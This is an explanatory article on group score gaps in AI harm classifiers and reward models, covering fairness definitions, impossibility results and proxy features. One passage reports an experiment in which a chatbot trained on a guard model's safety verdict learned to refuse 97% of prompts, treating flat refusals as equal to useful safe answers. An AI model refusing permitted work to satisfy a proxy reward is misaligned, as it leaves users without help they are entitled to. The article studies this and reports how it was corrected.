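# Score gaps between social groups in AI harm classifiers and reward models

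## How harm classifiers and reward models turn text into scores

A harm classifier is a model that scores text or images for harmfulness, and companies use its scores to decide what to block. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and each score is meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use these scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Neither kind of model is normally given information about anyone's race, sex or religion, but researchers have found that both can score social groups differently. A score gap is a systematic difference between groups, either in the scores or in the error rates of decisions based on them.

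*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) audits the safety filters around text-to-image models. In one example, the prompt is for a black and white photograph of an unmade bed with an open laptop on the sheets. NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, gives the prompt a toxicity score of 0.07 when it is written in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach. The same request scores 0.69 in African American English (AAE), the variety associated with Black Americans. The filter's cut-off is 0.5, so it passes the SAE version and flags the AAE one. A score gap is the average difference over many such pairs, and in this audit the harmless AAE prompts scored 0.14 higher on average than their SAE versions.

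Race, sex, religion and disability are protected attributes, traits for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A spelling such as "sittin'" is a proxy feature because it is statistically associated with a protected attribute, in this case race. A model that reacts to the spelling can therefore treat racial groups differently.

### Harm classifiers

Developers traditionally train harm classifiers on examples that people have labelled. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it, a developer sets a policy, collects thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under that policy, and trains a classifier on the labels. The policy is not an input to the classifier, so training pushes it towards whatever patterns separate the unsafe examples from the safe ones, including patterns the policy's writers never had in mind.

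The trained classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone then picks a threshold, and anything that scores above it counts as harmful. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence. A difference of 0.1 between two groups' scores may change no decisions if nearly every text scores far below the threshold, but it may change many if most scores are close to it.

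In some systems, a higher score only means a worse text. In others, scores are calibrated, so about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 belong in the category. OpenAI announced calibrated scores in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, but many older systems never offered them.

Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017, is the best known of the older toxicity detectors. It scores short texts for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness or disrespect that makes people leave a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and is critical. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike real comment sections, and researchers mostly chose their own thresholds for each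 study. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers, so the same text could get a different score a year later. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after December 31, 2026. Much of the published evidence on score gaps therefore concerns a system that nobody will be able to query.

Moderation services cover a wider range of harms. OpenAI's current service, built on GPT-4o, accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. Microsoft sells a comparable service, Azure AI Content Safety. General-purpose models can also classify harmful content when prompted. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares systems for supervising language models, including the Microsoft service, dedicated guard models, and general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and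 GPT-5.4.

A guard model is usually a language model that developers run alongside a chatbot. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how this separate model checks the user's prompt, the chatbot's response, or both against a safety policy, so that developers don't rely only on the chatbot's own good behaviour. Guard models in use in 2026 include Meta's Llama Guard 4, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included 18 guard models in a single benchmark.

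The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two aspects of training a harm classifier that bear on group differences. First, people made only a small part of the labelling judgments. The training set has over 1.19 million samples, some of them synthetic, and several Qwen language models voted on labels for the unlabelled ones, with a small human-labelled set as the reference. The classifier can therefore pick up any biases those models have. Second, the mix of training examples affects how strict the classifier is. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the resulting model reclassified some borderline texts from unsafe to safe, although the policy had not changed. The team used this effect to train stricter and looser versions, then marked the texts on which the versions disagreed as "controversial", a third verdict that a deployer can treat as either safe or unsafe.

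OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text and reasons about how the policy applies before classifying the text. It may be less prone to learning accidental patterns than a model trained only on labelled examples, but its earlier training still influences its judgments. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform it. It is also slow. For its own products, OpenAI in some domains runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the texts they flag to a reasoning model, so a text that the fast classifier misses may never reach the reasoning model.

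### Reward models

Training a reward model starts with comparisons between responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia collected one set. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses, and chose among six options running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus a seventh for pairs in which neither response was valid. They could not declare a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs, and they agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then dropped the tasks with widely scattered answers, about a tenth, and also the 22% of samples where the average preference was near zero, which raised agreement to 0.88. This filtering is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it means the model learns from the comparisons on which this particular pool of annotators happened to agree. If they share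 a taste or a prejudice, filtering for agreement will not remove it.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard reward model as a language model that outputs a single number at the end of the response and is trained on preference labels from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

The usual training objective is the Bradley–Terry loss. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it is

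$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: take the preferred answer's score, subtract the rejected answer's score, and read the result as a probability that the preferred answer wins. The loss is small when that probability is high. If the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. If the two are level, the loss is 0.69, and if the preferred answer is 2 points behind, it is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to bring the average loss down over all the pairs.

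The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 points to both changes nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective needs no absolute labels and requires only that the model rank pairs correctly. Training therefore determines how answers to the same prompt compare with each other, but the general level of scores can drift from prompt to prompt. If answers to a question in AAE score lower on average than answers to the same question in SAE, the gap could be a real penalty, or it could be an offset between the two prompts that the training objective gave the model no reason to remove.

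Some reward models learn to predict absolute ratings instead. Annotators grade each response on its own, say from 1 to 5, and training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual grades, so the level of the score is meaningful. Wang and colleagues trained both types on the same prompts and responses, apparently the first comparison on properly matched data. On RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two answers, the best rating-based model scored 93.0 and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either type. A combination of the two methods scored 94.1. *RRC* (2026) also distinguishes reward models that output a number from generative ones, which write out a judgment in words.

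### Where the scores act

The most visible use of these scores is blocking. An application can refuse a prompt, withhold an answer, send a post to a human reviewer or act against an account that keeps submitting flagged content. OpenAI recommends treating its scores as signals for the application's own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions, but developers can still block flagged content automatically.

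Developers also use these scores to filter the text they train language models on. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective API for this. If such a filter over-flags a dialect, the language model trains on less of it, and users get no notice that text is missing.

Ranking is the simplest use of a reward model. The developer has the language model write several answers to each prompt, scores them all, and keeps the best for further training. This is called rejection sampling, and Lambert teaches it together with reward models in *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective for reinforcement learning, which is to change the language model so that its answers earn a higher average reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.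 Raising or lowering the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount doesn't affect which model is best by this measure. Scoring one answer to a prompt above another does affect it, and training will push the model toward the higher-scoring answer whether or not anyone intended that preference.

The Qwen team ran an experiment that shows how literally training can follow a score. They used Qwen3Guard's verdict as the reward for a small chatbot, with 1 for a safe response and 0 for anything else. Judged by a different guard model, the share of safe responses went from 65% to 100%. The refusal rate went from 13% to 97%. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so many of those refusals were defensible, but when the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, the chatbot stayed 98% safe while refusing only 5% of the time. The guard's verdict had never distinguished a useful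 safe answer from a flat refusal, and so neither did the chatbot. (The experiment also shows that the line between a harm classifier and a reward model is one of use. Here the same model was both.)

### Writers, targets and errors

A text can involve the social group of the person who wrote it (the writer's group) or the group it is about (the target group). The bedroom prompt involves only the writer's group, because it mentions no people and signals a group only through its spelling and sentence structure. The standard example for the target group is "I am a gay man". Jigsaw's own evaluation found that an early version of Perspective API scored this sentence as toxic merely because it names an identity. The writer belongs to the target group here, but the classifier was reacting to the named group, and a journalist quoting the sentence would have got the same score.

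A developer could in principle build a classifier that ignores dialect spelling, but a hate classifier has to consider identity words because the definition of hate depends on them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) counts hateful content aimed at an ethnic or religious group as hate, but the same content aimed at chess players as only harassment. It also acknowledges that the model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes. The difficulty with dialect is more that nobody notices the bias, because, as Song and colleagues point out, users rarely state their group in a prompt.

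Once a threshold is set, a classifier can make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts it misses. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on the same items from seven benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless content and missed 8% of the harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless content and missed 54% of the harmful content. A platform that switched from one model to the other would change which people its mistakes affect.

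False positives first harm the writer, whose post disappears or whose request fails. When mentions of a group trigger them, they harm anyone who wants to talk about that group, very often its own members. False negatives harm the people the text attacks and those who have to read it. If a classifier misses more abuse of one religion than of another, followers of the first get less protection. Misses can also depend on the writer's dialect, in which case the people exposed are presumably, in large part, other speakers of that dialect. Both errors can harm the same community at once, and Kim and colleagues describe the safety layer they audited as "more restrictive and less protective" for dialect speakers.

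Reward models don't flag text, so they have no false positives in this sense. The nearest equivalent is an answer that scores lower than an equally good one. Training then steers a language model away from such answers, which harms the people who later use it.

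## What it means for scores to be fair between groups

Whether a score gap is unfair depends on what should be equal between the groups, and researchers disagree about that. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren et al., 2020) cites a review that lists twenty definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible with each other. Five of them are enough to understand most of the evidence on harm classifiers.

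In the formulas below, $G$ is the group, $S$ is the score, $\hat Y = 1$ means the classifier flags the text, and $Y = 1$ means the text is harmful. $G$ can be the writer's group or the target group. The arithmetic is the same either way, but a classifier can be fair under one grouping and unfair under the other.

### Five definitions

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group's texts:

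$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = b)$$

The usual measure is the difference between two groups in the share of comments flagged. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, computed it for four commercial moderation services. For OpenAI's service, the difference was 0.132 on sexual orientation, or about 13 percentage points between comments about heterosexual people and comments about people of other orientations. On disability, it was 0.033.

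These figures are hard to interpret because the formula doesn't include $Y$. The comments come from a dataset that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues built at Jigsaw for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Its raters called 28% of the comments mentioning gay or lesbian people toxic, and 23% of those mentioning heterosexual people, so a classifier that matched the raters perfectly would show a gap of about 0.06 between those two groups. A coin flip, which Achara and Chhabra use as their "always fair" baseline, satisfies demographic parity but is useless as a classifier.

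Conditional statistical parity is the same comparison, restricted to texts that share some legitimate factor $L$:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid L = 1, G = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid L = 1, G = b)$$

Achara and Chhabra set $L = 1$ for comments that a separate language classifier rated as negative towards the people mentioned. This makes the comments compared across groups more alike, provided that classifier treats the groups evenly. Otherwise, its bias would distort the comparison.

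Equalized odds brings in the truth about each text:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, G = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, G = b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

When $y = 0$, this means that the false positive rates are equal, so a harmless joke is equally likely to be removed whichever group it belongs to. When $y = 1$, it means that the classifier catches the same share of harmful texts in each group. This share is the true positive rate (TPR), or one minus the false negative rate.

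Calibration within groups turns the question round. It starts from the score and asks how often the text is harmful:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, G = b) = s$$

If 70% of the SAE texts that score 0.7 were harmful but only 50% of the AAE texts with that score were, a moderator who treated them alike would be making a mistake, and one who knew about the difference would have a reason to treat the dialects differently. The counterpart of calibration for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity, which requires the share of flags that are right, called the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold. This can happen when one group's flagged texts mostly score just above the threshold and another's score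 far above it.

Counterfactual fairness concerns the individual case:

$$P_{do(G = a)}(\hat Y \mid X) = P_{do(G = b)}(\hat Y \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is what the model knows about the case, and $do(G = a)$ means setting the group to $a$ in a causal model of how the data came about. The definition requires that the decision would have been the same if this writer had belonged to the other group. A paired test approximates this by rewriting the text. Song and colleagues note that this is only an approximation, because the full definition also needs a model of the writer's background, and a writer from another group might have asked a different question.

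Boeschoten and colleagues see it as a drawback that counterfactual fairness treats every effect of group membership as illegitimate. This is awkward for hate speech, because a slur can be friendly between members of the group it names and an attack when an outsider uses it. A classifier that took the writer's group into account would violate counterfactual fairness with respect to the writer. A looser version lets the analyst accept some causal paths from group to decision and block only the others, so any disagreement about which paths are acceptable is at least explicit.

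### Measures that need no threshold

Demographic parity and equalized odds, as defined above, depend on the cut-off, so a gap measured at one cut-off partly reflects that choice. When Achara and Chhabra raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective API became fairer by their measures and Google's other moderation service became less fair.

Borkan and colleagues avoid the problem by using measures built on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text scores below a randomly chosen harmful one. An AUC of 1.0 means the model orders every such pair correctly, and random guessing would give 0.5. They separate the texts that mention a given identity (the subgroup) from the rest (the background) and compute three versions of AUC. In the table, a plus marks toxic texts, a minus marks non-toxic ones, and $g$ marks the subgroup.

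| Measure | Formula | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | $P(S_g^- < S_g^+)$ | The model confuses toxic and harmless texts about the group |
| Background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC | $P(S_g^- < S^+)$ | Harmless texts about the group outscore toxic texts about other things, so false positives are likely |
| Background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC | $P(S^- < S_g^+)$ | Toxic texts about the group score below harmless texts about other things, so false negatives are likely |

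The first public version of Perspective's toxicity model shows why one number isn't enough to measure fairness between groups. On 77,000 template sentences, its subgroup AUC for the word "homosexual" was 0.98, so it separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word almost perfectly. Its BPSN AUC, which compares harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences that don't, was 0.43, so the harmless sentence scored higher more often than not. The model had shifted the scores of all sentences containing the word upwards, and no single threshold could work for both them and the rest. In a later version, which Jigsaw had trained to reduce the problem, the BPSN AUC was 0.91.

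A shift can also be real without being large enough to put texts in the wrong order. For that case Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which compares like with like. For harmless texts it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - P(S^- > S_g^-)$$

and there is a twin for toxic ones. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 meaning that neither side tends to score higher. For harmless sentences with the word "gay" it went from 0.48 to 0.47 between the two versions, which is to say that it hardly moved, while the BPSN AUC for the same word improved from 0.57 to 0.84. The later model still scored harmless sentences about gay people above nearly all other harmless sentences. It had merely stopped scoring so many of them above the toxic ones. Whether the remaining shift matters depends on the use: a platform that removes only the highest scores may never act on it, but one that sends comments to human reviewers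 in order of score will.

All of these measures take each text's label as given, so the share of toxic texts in each group doesn't distort them. In this respect they are similar to equalized odds. They don't measure calibration, since squaring every score would change the calibration but leave each AUC the same. Borkan and colleagues also simulate a case that none of the measures detects, in which one group's scores spread more widely around the same averages.

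### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict became widely known through an argument about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both races. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova showed that, because recorded reoffending rates differed between the two groups, a score whose high-risk ratings were right equally often for both could not also have equal error rates.

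The derivation carries over directly to harmful text. Let $p$ be the share of a group's texts that are harmful, its base rate. Correct flags then make up $p \times \text{TPR}$ of all the group's texts, and wrong flags make up $(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$, where FPR is the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is therefore

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

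and solving for the false positive rate gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same TPR and PPV, only $p/(1-p)$ can differ on the right side of the equation, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments from each of two groups, and 10% of group A's comments and 20% of group B's are harmful. A classifier catches 80% of the harmful comments in each group, and 80% of the comments it flags in each group are harmful. In group A, it catches 80 of the 100 harmful comments and wrongly flags 20 of the 900 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 2.2%. In group B, it catches 160 of 200 and wrongly flags 40 of 800, a rate of 5.0%. A harmless comment from group B is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though the classifier catches the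 same share of harmful comments in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

The developer can remove that difference by lowering group B's false positive rate to 2.2%, but keeping 80% of flags right would then mean catching only 36% of group B's harmful comments. The developer can instead hold TPR at 80% and the false positive rate at 2.2% for both groups, which is equalized odds. Then 90% of the flags on group B are right but only 80% of those on group A, so a flag no longer means the same thing in both groups. Chouldechova thinks this second option may be preferable in some cases, and it looks like the milder one in this example. One way to achieve equalized odds is to use a different threshold for each group, which requires knowing the group. The text itself usually shows which group it is about, but usually not which group its writer belongs to.

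Base rates in real data can differ by this much. In the Jigsaw dataset, raters labelled 15% of comments mentioning men as toxic, compared with 28% of those mentioning gay or lesbian people. With TPR and PPV at 0.8 again, the formula gives false positive rates of 3.5% and 7.9%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores, without any threshold. Besides calibration within groups, they require that harmful cases get the same average score in both groups, and that harmless cases do too. Call these two averages $m_1$ and $m_0$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so in each group

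$$p = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

which rearranges to $p(1 - m_1 + m_0) = m_0$. Two different values of $p$ can satisfy this only if $m_0 = 0$ and $m_1 = 1$. Every harmless case then scores 0 and every harmful one scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

All three conditions can therefore hold only when prediction is perfect, which leaves no errors to distribute, or when the base rates are equal. Equal base rates make the conditions compatible but don't guarantee that they hold. A classifier that over-flags AAE will go on doing so even if AAE and SAE texts are harmful equally often. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment, so replacing the classifier with moderators would not remove the conflict.

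Demographic parity can also conflict with equal error rates. A group's flag rate is $p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$, where $p$ is the group's base rate. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their flag rates must differ, unless TPR equals FPR, which would make the classifier no better than chance.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that the same incompatibilities arise when group information is removed from the model's internal representation of the text so that no later step can use it. If representations have the same distribution in every group, demographic parity follows, but calibration by groups is lost. Matching the distributions across groups separately for harmful and harmless texts gives equalized odds instead, which is also incompatible with calibration.

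### When the base rates are wrong

So far we have treated $p$ as the true share of texts that are harmful. In practice, it is the share that somebody labelled harmful, and those labels may be biased.

In the forum example, suppose instead that 10% of comments are truly harmful in both groups, but annotators wrongly mark 100 of group B's 900 harmless comments as harmful because of their dialect. The labelled base rates are still 10% and 20%. A classifier that reproduces these labels exactly will pass every test above that uses labels, because measured against them it is calibrated and makes no errors in either group. Measured against actual harm, its false positive rate is 11% for group B and zero for group A. A more accurate classifier would look worse on these tests, because its correct decisions on those 100 comments would be scored as errors.

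Chouldechova raises the same worry about COMPAS, where the data show who was rearrested rather than who reoffended. US police clear fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, fairness tests based on arrest records may be misleading.

Applying a fairness correction to predictions of a flawed label doesn't necessarily remove the bias that comes from the label. Boeschoten and colleagues used data from a health-care algorithm that treated patients' costs as a proxy for their health. When they adjusted the cost prediction for race and checked it against the number of chronic conditions, another sign of health, the racial difference shrank only slightly. It shrank more when they combined several imperfect indicators into an estimate of underlying health, though that method requires assumptions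 about how the indicators relate to health and to each other.

Assuming that groups never really differ is no safer. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) points out that equalising selection rates assumes mismeasurement is the only reason base rates differ, when structural inequality is usually present in the same domains. Some of the 28% surely reflects real abuse of gay people online, but some may reflect raters reacting to the topic. Sampling may also matter, because Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to choose some of the comments that raters would check for identity mentions. They acknowledge that their measures assume reliable labels and that this assumption fails in some uses.

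### Definitions for reward models

Since reward models don't flag text, these definitions need adapting. The simplest adaptation is the average reward gap, which Song and colleagues treat as a form of demographic parity. If two groups send prompts with equally good answers, their average rewards should differ by at most a small tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\big|\,E[r \mid G = a] - E[r \mid G = b]\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

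In one study, eight reward models scored abstracts of scientific papers from eight fields, with 2,000 papers per field. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the answer was the abstract the researchers had written. For every model, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. The groups are occupations, such as physicist and economist, so this is not direct evidence about race or religion. Treating the gaps as unfair also assumes that abstracts from all eight fields are equally good answers, which is plausible but untested.

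A deeper difficulty is that the comparison runs across prompts, where the level of the scores can drift. Take any reward model $r$ and add to it a quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the answer. The new model is $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. In the difference that enters the Bradley–Terry loss, the addition cancels:

$$r'(x, y_w) - r'(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) + c(x) - r(x, y_l) - c(x) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

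The loss is the same for every pair in every dataset. If $c(x)$ is −3 for prompts in AAE and 0 for all others, the average reward gap changes by 3 points while the loss stays the same. A different choice of $c(x)$ would close the gap, also without changing the loss. Preference training therefore does not determine how scores compare across prompts. In a real model, that presumably depends on its starting point, its architecture and whatever generalises from other prompts.

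An offset $c(x)$ shared by all answers to a prompt doesn't affect the choice among them, but it can still do harm if the developer keeps only prompt-and-answer pairs above a fixed reward, because prompts with a low $c(x)$ would drop out of the training data. An average reward gap is best read as a warning about that kind of use. To test whether a model penalises a dialect in answers, a researcher should hold the prompt fixed and vary the answer.

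Adding the same constant to every reward can distort a poorly chosen measure of fairness. Song and colleagues divide the largest gap between fields by the model's mean reward, so that models with different scales can be compared. If two fields average 2 and 3 points, the result is 40%. Adding 10 points to every reward reduces it to 8%, with no change in how the model ranks anything. Their results range from 9.78% to 262.89%, except for one model at −111.52%. Their conclusion that the best reward models are also fairer depends heavily on the measure. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B, which ranked first in accuracy, has the second-smallest gap by this calculation but the second-largest by the F-statistic, which compares differences between fields with the spread within them.

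Reward models that learn from absolute ratings are different, because their squared-error loss depends on the level of the score. If the predictions for a prompt are right on average, adding an offset $c(x)$ raises the mean squared error by $c(x)^2$, so training pushes the offset towards zero. A gap between groups' prompts then means that the model predicts lower ratings for the answers to one group's prompts. The answers may be worse or the annotators may be prejudiced, but the gap isn't an arbitrary result of the training objective. Later processing can stop the gap from reflecting the predicted ratings. ArmoRM, one of the models that Song and colleagues tested, passes its predicted ratings through a further layer that brings the average reward for every field close to zero.

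Another approach asks how well the model predicts each group's preferences. The gap in accuracy is

$$\big|\,P(r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l) \mid G = a) - P(r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l) \mid G = b)\,\big|$$

where $G$ is now the group of the people who expressed the preferences. The prompt constant cancels, so the measure is sound for either kind of reward model. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, trained one reward model on the pooled preferences of groups that wanted different things. In their controlled, noise-free setting, the best-served and worst-served groups ended up 15.9 percentage points apart. Personalised reward models, which adapt to each user, do not remove the problem. *PAFO* (2026) traces uneven accuracy in three such methods to how many other people in the training data share a user's tastes. These groups are clusters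 of preference, which may or may not line up with race or religion. Equal accuracy also has an obvious limit, because if annotators from every group prefer answers in SAE, a model can predict all of them equally well and penalise AAE every time.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, recast the whole task as fair classification, so that developers can build fairness constraints into training. Each pair of answers becomes a yes-or-no case: does the model rank the human-preferred answer higher? The model's probability of doing so is $q = \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry loss. They then define three conditions on the average of $q$:

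- Demographic parity: the average is equal across groups.
- Equalized odds: it is equal across groups among the pairs that the model ranks correctly, and again among those it ranks wrongly.
- Counterfactual fairness: it is equal across groups among people who share some permitted attribute, such as age.

These definitions share names with the ones for harm classifiers but have different meanings. Since $y_w$ is always the answer that people preferred, "demographic parity" here is close to equal accuracy, and it doesn't require that groups receive equal rewards. "Equalized odds" conditions on whether the reward model was right, while the usual version conditions on a true label that doesn't depend on the model. "Counterfactual fairness" involves no counterfactual and is what other researchers would call conditional statistical parity. All three definitions are usable, and the prompt constant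 doesn't affect them, but satisfying one of them doesn't establish the same kind of fairness as satisfying the harm classifier definition with the same name.

### Whether a score means the same thing for every group

Nobody can directly observe toxicity or the quality of an answer. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call such things constructs and distinguish them from the data that stand in for them, as cost stood in for health. They argue that many harms discussed as fairness problems come from a mismatch between the construct and its stand-in. They also argue that disputes over definitions of fairness, including the one about COMPAS, are disputes about values, and that the mathematics makes them harder for outsiders to join.

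Psychologists have long had a name for the demand that a score mean the same thing for everyone. Measurement invariance, in a 1993 definition that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, restate, requires that

$$F(S \mid \xi, G = g) = F(S \mid \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the true amount of the thing measured and $F$ is the distribution of scores. Applied to a harm classifier, texts that are equally harmful must have the same distribution of scores whichever group they involve. This closely resembles equalized odds, with the label replaced by the thing that the label was supposed to record. The classifier that reproduced the dialect-biased labels passed equalized odds, but it fails measurement invariance.

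A score can "mean the same thing" across groups in two senses. Jacobs and Wallach use the phrase for predictive parity, which requires that items with the same score be equally likely to be harmful, whichever group they concern. Under measurement invariance, equally harmful items have the same distribution of scores in every group. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a classifier generally can't satisfy both, as Chouldechova's formula shows.

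A simple model from the same literature separates two ways in which invariance can fail:

$$S = \alpha_g + \lambda_g\, \xi + \text{noise}$$

If $\alpha_g$ is higher for one group, all of its texts score too high by the same amount, which is roughly what the early Perspective model did with the word "homosexual". If $\lambda_g$ is lower, the score responds less to real harm in that group's texts. A separate threshold for the group can compensate for a difference in $\alpha_g$ but not for a low $\lambda_g$, because a threshold can't restore information that the score lacks. In a reward model trained on preferences, the prompt constant acts like an $\alpha$ that training doesn't determine.

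All of this is hard to test because $\xi$ is unknown. Educational testers faced the same problem decades ago. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) recounts how they came to call a question unbiased if people of equal ability had the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. They mostly measured ability by scores on the test that contained the question. This method can detect an odd question among many fair ones, but not bias that runs throughout the test.

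Unlike people, sentences can be made identical except for the group they mention. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) use HateCheck, a suite of test sentences with known labels, to measure each group's excess error over the other groups on identical sentences. All four language models they tested as hate classifiers exceeded 95% balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences), but two of them missed hateful statements about women markedly more often than the same statements about other groups. The method assumes that changing the group doesn't change the harm of a sentence, and Wang and Song rely on HateCheck's labels for this assumption.

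## How a feature comes to stand in for a protected attribute

A classifier can wrongly flag one group's texts more often than another's without ever receiving anyone's group as an input. Suppose that a dialect marker, such as a particular spelling, appears in 60% of group A's harmless texts and 5% of group B's. The classifier flags 10% of the harmless texts that contain the marker and 2% of those that don't, whoever wrote them. The false positive rates are then

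$$\text{FPR}_A = 0.60 \times 0.10 + 0.40 \times 0.02 = 0.068$$

$$\text{FPR}_B = 0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.024$$

or 6.8% and 2.4%. Two writers who both use the marker run the same 10% risk. Group A has the higher rate only because its members use the marker more often.

Subtracting one rate from the other gives a general formula for the gap:

$$\text{gap} = (q_A - q_B)(f_1 - f_0) = 0.55 \times 0.08 = 0.044$$

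Here $q$ is the share of a group's harmless texts that contain the marker, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the shares of harmless texts that the classifier flags with and without it. The first bracket measures how closely the marker tracks the group, and the second measures how much the flag rate differs between texts with and without the marker. If either is zero, there is no gap, so a classifier whose flags don't depend on the marker produces no gap even when the marker tracks the group perfectly.

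Training can produce the second bracket without any intention on the developer's part. Suppose that the two groups write equally many texts, and that annotators labelled 20% of group A's texts and 10% of group B's as harmful. Within each group, the marker is equally common in harmful and harmless texts, so it says nothing about harm. Pool the groups, however, and 19% of the texts with the marker carry a "harmful" label, compared with 13% of those without it. A classifier that can't see the group will find the marker useful. (Whether the difference in labels reflects real harm or the annotators' reactions is a separate question, which studies of training labels address.)

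### Why deleting a marker is not enough

A developer can't fix this by removing the protected attribute from the inputs, because the inputs never included it. Removing one marker of a dialect wouldn't fix it either, because the dialect's other features carry the same information.

Suppose ten weaker markers each appear in 30% of group A's texts and 10% of group B's, independently of one another. Guessing "group A" when one particular marker appears, and "group B" otherwise, is right only 60% of the time. Guessing "group A" when at least two of the ten appear is right 79% of the time. If the developer deletes one marker, the remaining nine still give 79%. With twenty such markers, the figure would be 88%. Real markers tend to occur together, so the numbers would differ, but the other markers would still make up for a deleted one.

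*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) reaches the same conclusion about insurers and employers. If a trait helps predict the outcome and the model has no more direct source for that information, removing the obvious proxies leads the model to use less obvious ones.

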